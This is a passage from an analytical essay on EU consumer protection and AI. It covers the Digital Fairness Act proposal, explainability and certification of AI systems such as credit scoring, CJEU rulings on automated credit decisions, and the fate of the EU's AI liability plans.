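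Some politicians question the distinction itself. At a committee meeting two days before the proposal, the Social Democrat MEP Christel Schaldemose said that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). If she is right, Parliament has a reason to extend Article 13 to all consumers.

Business groups want less regulation. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations call for effective enforcement and attention to genuine gaps, without unnecessary burdens on companies that already comply. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), published by a privacy think tank six months before the proposal, argued that special rules for vulnerable groups would be redundant and harm privacy. The privacy objection is serious, because a company that must protect vulnerable people may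 first have to identify them. The Commission has partly addressed this objection by not requiring companies to collect more data, but this weakens the ban.

The Commission expects the whole set of measures to prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That figure doesn't show what the rule on prices would achieve by itself.

As of early December 2026, the act is still a proposal that Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council have yet to negotiate. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert reactions, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) cite a timetable under which it would bind companies in full by 2030 at the latest.

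## Decisions that cannot be explained: liability, explanation and certification

Customers can see prices and contract terms on the screen, but when a scoring program refuses the phone shop's customer an instalment plan, the customer sees only the refusal. The customer then has to find out the reasons for it before challenging it or claiming compensation. Much of Wendland's work on artificial intelligence deals with this kind of problem, although his examples concern patients and company managers, not consumers.

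### Why fault and causation are hard to prove

In his 2021 interview with the University of Graz, Wendland traced the black-box effect to the way learning systems work. They develop their own models and adapt their behaviour as they learn, so nobody can predict or check what such a system will do in future. In Wendland's view, this makes fault and causation practically impossible to prove. (The printed interview blames "mangelnde Opazität", a lack of opacity, which is evidently a slip for a lack of transparency.)

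This explanation combines two difficulties that needn't occur together. A system that keeps learning after its release is hard to predict, while one with millions of internal values is hard to interpret even if it never changes. A traditional credit score may have neither problem, because it can be a fixed formula that adds up points for a few facts about the customer. The customer can't see the formula because the company keeps it secret, which a court can remedy.

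Florian Möslein's (2023) chapter on AI in company boards follows Wendland's chapter on certification in the same book. Möslein is less troubled by opacity than Wendland, though he doesn't reply to him. He accepts the argument that the law has no reason to treat delegation to a machine differently from delegation to an employee, since nobody can look inside an employee's head either. This argument is reasonably convincing for a supervisory board, which mainly needs to know whether the managers kept control. It is less convincing for a customer in a dispute, who can call an employee as a witness but can't question a program.

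Möslein also asks who is liable when delegated decisions go wrong. Borrowing from the rules on algorithmic securities trading, he suggests that people who delegate to an algorithm shouldn't be liable for its individual mistakes. In return, they would have to make sure that it runs stably and decides lawfully, understand broadly how it works, and document it properly. He has directors in mind, but if courts applied the same standard to lenders, a customer wrongly refused credit would have no claim against a lender that had chosen and supervised its software carefully.

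### Systems that explain their recommendations

Wendland works on two remedies, explanation and certification. In Graz, he and Stefan Thalmann, a specialist in big data, set out to build a system that explains its recommendations to people making major business and political decisions. The University of Graz reported in 2021 that such explanations were already standard in medicine but new in business forecasting. Diagnostic software, for example, can mark the parts of an MRI image on which it mainly based a diagnosis.

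In a decision about a company merger, there is nothing comparable to mark. In *Zertifizierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Polzer, Thalmann and Wendland (2023) explain that managers weigh the software's forecast against many other considerations, and that suitable methods for explaining such decisions don't yet exist. Credit scoring, which they don't discuss, looks easier to explain. A score usually comes from a list of facts about one person, so the software can at least show which facts counted most.

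The chapter mentions two methods that would suit a refused customer. One highlights the importance of individual features, and might show that two recent changes of address lowered the score most. The other presents contrasting cases, and might show that the same customer would have got the instalment plan with only one change of address. The contrasting case is probably more useful to a consumer, because it shows how close the decision was and which fact to check for errors.

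Polzer and colleagues warn that these methods produce hints that the decision-maker has to interpret in context, rather than objective or neutral explanations. Consumers usually can't ask a data analyst for help with that, as a manager can, and they also have to worry that the company chose the most flattering explanation available.

### What certification would check

Polzer and colleagues begin their account of certification by distinguishing conventional software from machine learning. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so a tester can compare each part with its specification. A learning system derives its rules from training data, and reading the source code doesn't reveal them. It may also give right answers for the wrong reasons. One program for recognising skin cancer learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy.

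They group existing approaches to certification by what the examiner looks at:

- **The development process.** The examiner asks whether the developers considered matters such as bias, privacy and robustness at each stage. There is no shortage of guidance, since organisations had published more than 167 sets of principles for trustworthy AI by April 2020.
- **The documentation.** Developers record what the system is for, where the training data came from, which design choices they made and who was involved, in a form that a knowledgeable outsider can follow.
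- **The model itself.** The examiner uses explainable AI to see which features drive the results, and then tests the system's limits.

Systems that learn continuously are hard to document. A complete record would have to include every intermediate version of the algorithm and all the data that influenced it, which soon becomes technically and economically unrealistic.

In the chapter's practical example, cameras monitor a sterile filling line in a drug factory, and software detects when a person intervenes and classifies how critical the intervention is. The usual accuracy figures couldn't show whether the software relied on the relevant parts of the image, so specialists also examined test cases with an explanation tool. They confirmed that the software relied on those parts and not on something in the background. Polzer and colleagues report that this produced enough evidence to use the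 system in a heavily regulated industry.

Credit scoring would be harder to check in this way. A specialist can see that a wall behind the filling line is irrelevant, but nobody can tell just by looking whether a postcode is a fair reason to refuse a loan or a stand-in for ethnic origin. Somebody first has to decide which reasons are acceptable, and that is both a legal and a technical question.

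The chapter is mainly about software that supports company managers. Austrian law requires managers to act on adequate information, so the chapter argues that explainability is a legal necessity for them. It calls for common standards in each industry, built on a classification of what company law demands, but it doesn't set a standard that a system would have to meet or name a body that would issue certificates.

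According to the University of Oldenburg, Wendland's later "360-degree" procedure is meant to apply beyond management software, including to everyday tools such as ChatGPT. He was still developing it as of February 2026, and the university's description doesn't specify the criteria or who would do the certifying. The name may refer to the range of disciplines involved, since in 2022 the University of Graz used "360-degree perspective" for research that combined law and economics with psychology, philosophy and theology. The Graz university also expected Wendland's regulatory strategies to help people take complex decisions with AI "almost risk-free", a stronger claim than the certification chapter makes.

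### Two attempts to certify real systems

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, tried to certify a program that recognises emotions in faces. An art installation used the program to change a film's plot according to the viewer's expression. They worked through a long questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and assessed the program's reliability and fairness.

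They concluded that its reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation, but that certifying its fairness would take much more work. The developers had never defined what fairness meant for this program or which groups it should treat equally, so the researchers didn't calculate any fairness measures. They also found the questionnaire slow and sometimes repetitive.

The result shouldn't count too heavily against certification, because nobody had designed the program for it and the developers had stopped working on the program, so they couldn't fill the gaps. A lender's supplier would have a strong incentive to fill them. But the questionnaire relied entirely on documents and didn't require anyone to examine the code, which is a more general weakness if the supplier writes the documents.

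The testing company TÜV Austria has more experience with systems in use. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit catalogue that the company has developed since 2019 with researchers in Linz. The auditors require minimum performance levels that depend on the risk and a precise statistical definition of the situations in which the system will be used. They then test the system on independent samples from those situations. In their audits, they found developers who had let test data leak into training, ignored biases, or failed to check whether conditions had changed since the system's release.

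TÜV Austria has a commercial interest in certification, but its method solves part of the problem Wendland raises. An auditor can measure how often a system is wrong without knowing why. This helps consumers as a group more than it helps any individual. Suppose a scoring program wrongly refuses 2 per cent of 100,000 creditworthy applicants, and the certificate allows 3 per cent. The program passes, but the certificate does not explain any of the 2,000 wrong refusals.

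Certificates might at least help consumers choose. Heß, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Whitepaper Zertifizierung*, compare AI with baby food and lifts, whose safety few consumers can judge alone. The comparison fits a chatbot that people pick for themselves, but not credit scoring, because the lender picks the software and the applicant may not even know its name.

European law doesn't require an independent certificate for credit scoring either. Under the AI Act, the provider of a scoring system checks for itself whether the system meets the requirements. The think tank interface notes that when manufacturers can declare their own conformity, much depends on the authorities that supervise the market. It also warns that technical standards for AI can go out of date very quickly. An independent procedure like the one Wendland is developing could therefore be useful, if lenders had a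 reason to pay for it.

### A customer refused credit

The phone shop's customer already has some protection without certification, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software takes alone. The regulation's introductory recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still use such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, allowed by law or made with the customer's explicit consent. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

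Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision, but the bank often couldn't explain the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about Germany's best-known credit agency. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judgment left open how much the agency then has to disclose, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

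The Court took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found that she couldn't afford it. The credit agency told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the agency had treated her consistently.

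The Court of Justice instead held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, and this is very close to the contrasting cases that Polzer and colleagues describe. They had placed the right to an explanation in Article 22, whose text doesn't mention one.

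A company can't withhold all information by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

This kind of explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to verify. The woman could have used the expert's list of other scores to test what the agency told her, whereas she would have to trust a short summary. Wendland's two remedies could work together here, with a certifier checking in advance that a company's explanations match what its software does. He doesn't appear to have proposed this for credit scoring, but it follows from the drug-factory example.

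Two newer laws also cover decisions in which a human takes part. One is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. It covers any credit check that involves automated processing of personal data. The customer can demand a clear explanation from the lender, respond to it and ask for a review. This is now probably the most direct remedy for someone refused an instalment plan that falls under the directive, because they do not have to show that the software decided alone.

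The other is Article 86 of the AI Act. It entitles people seriously affected by a decision to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system has to provide the explanation. The right only applies where other EU law doesn't already grant it, so it should matter less for credit than for some other high-risk uses.

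It is also unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Article 86 was not postponed, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems was postponed, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that no explanation is owed before then.

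Older software may remain exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a type of system was lawfully on the market before the deadline, suppliers can keep selling it without additional obligations as long as its design stays the same. The act's wording seems to extend this exemption to lenders that use such systems.

### What became of the EU's liability plans

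An explanation may show that the refusal was wrong, but it doesn't compensate the customer for the more expensive loan they took out elsewhere. In the 2021 interview, Wendland mentioned European efforts to create a common liability regime for algorithms, and AI systems in particular. The Commission published two liability proposals in September 2022, but only one became law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have dealt most directly with the difficulty he described. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that this had influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The company could then have tried to disprove this. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because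 it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The directive would have been of limited help to the refused customer. It would have made existing claims easier to prove, but national law would still have determined which losses could be compensated. German tort law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

The new Product Liability Directive did become law, in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they weren't at fault, so victims no longer have to prove fault, one of the two things that Wendland considered practically impossible to prove. The other is the causal link. A court can presume the causal link, the defect or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and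 the claimant shows that they are likely. These rules should considerably help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, a case close to Wendland's example.

The directive will also benefit some consumers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. If a defective update to the photo-storage service wiped the customer's family pictures, the directive could cover the cost of recovering them. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, or discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. It therefore doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan or an inflated price, however badly the software worked.

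That leaves the GDPR, which does cover financial loss. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the regulation can claim compensation, and the company has to prove that it wasn't responsible. The customer must still prove the breach, the loss and the causal link between them. In practice, this means showing that the lender would have approved the instalment plan if it had handled the data lawfully, which is difficult without a good explanation of the score. The extra interest on a 600-euro phone is also small compared with the effort of making a claim.
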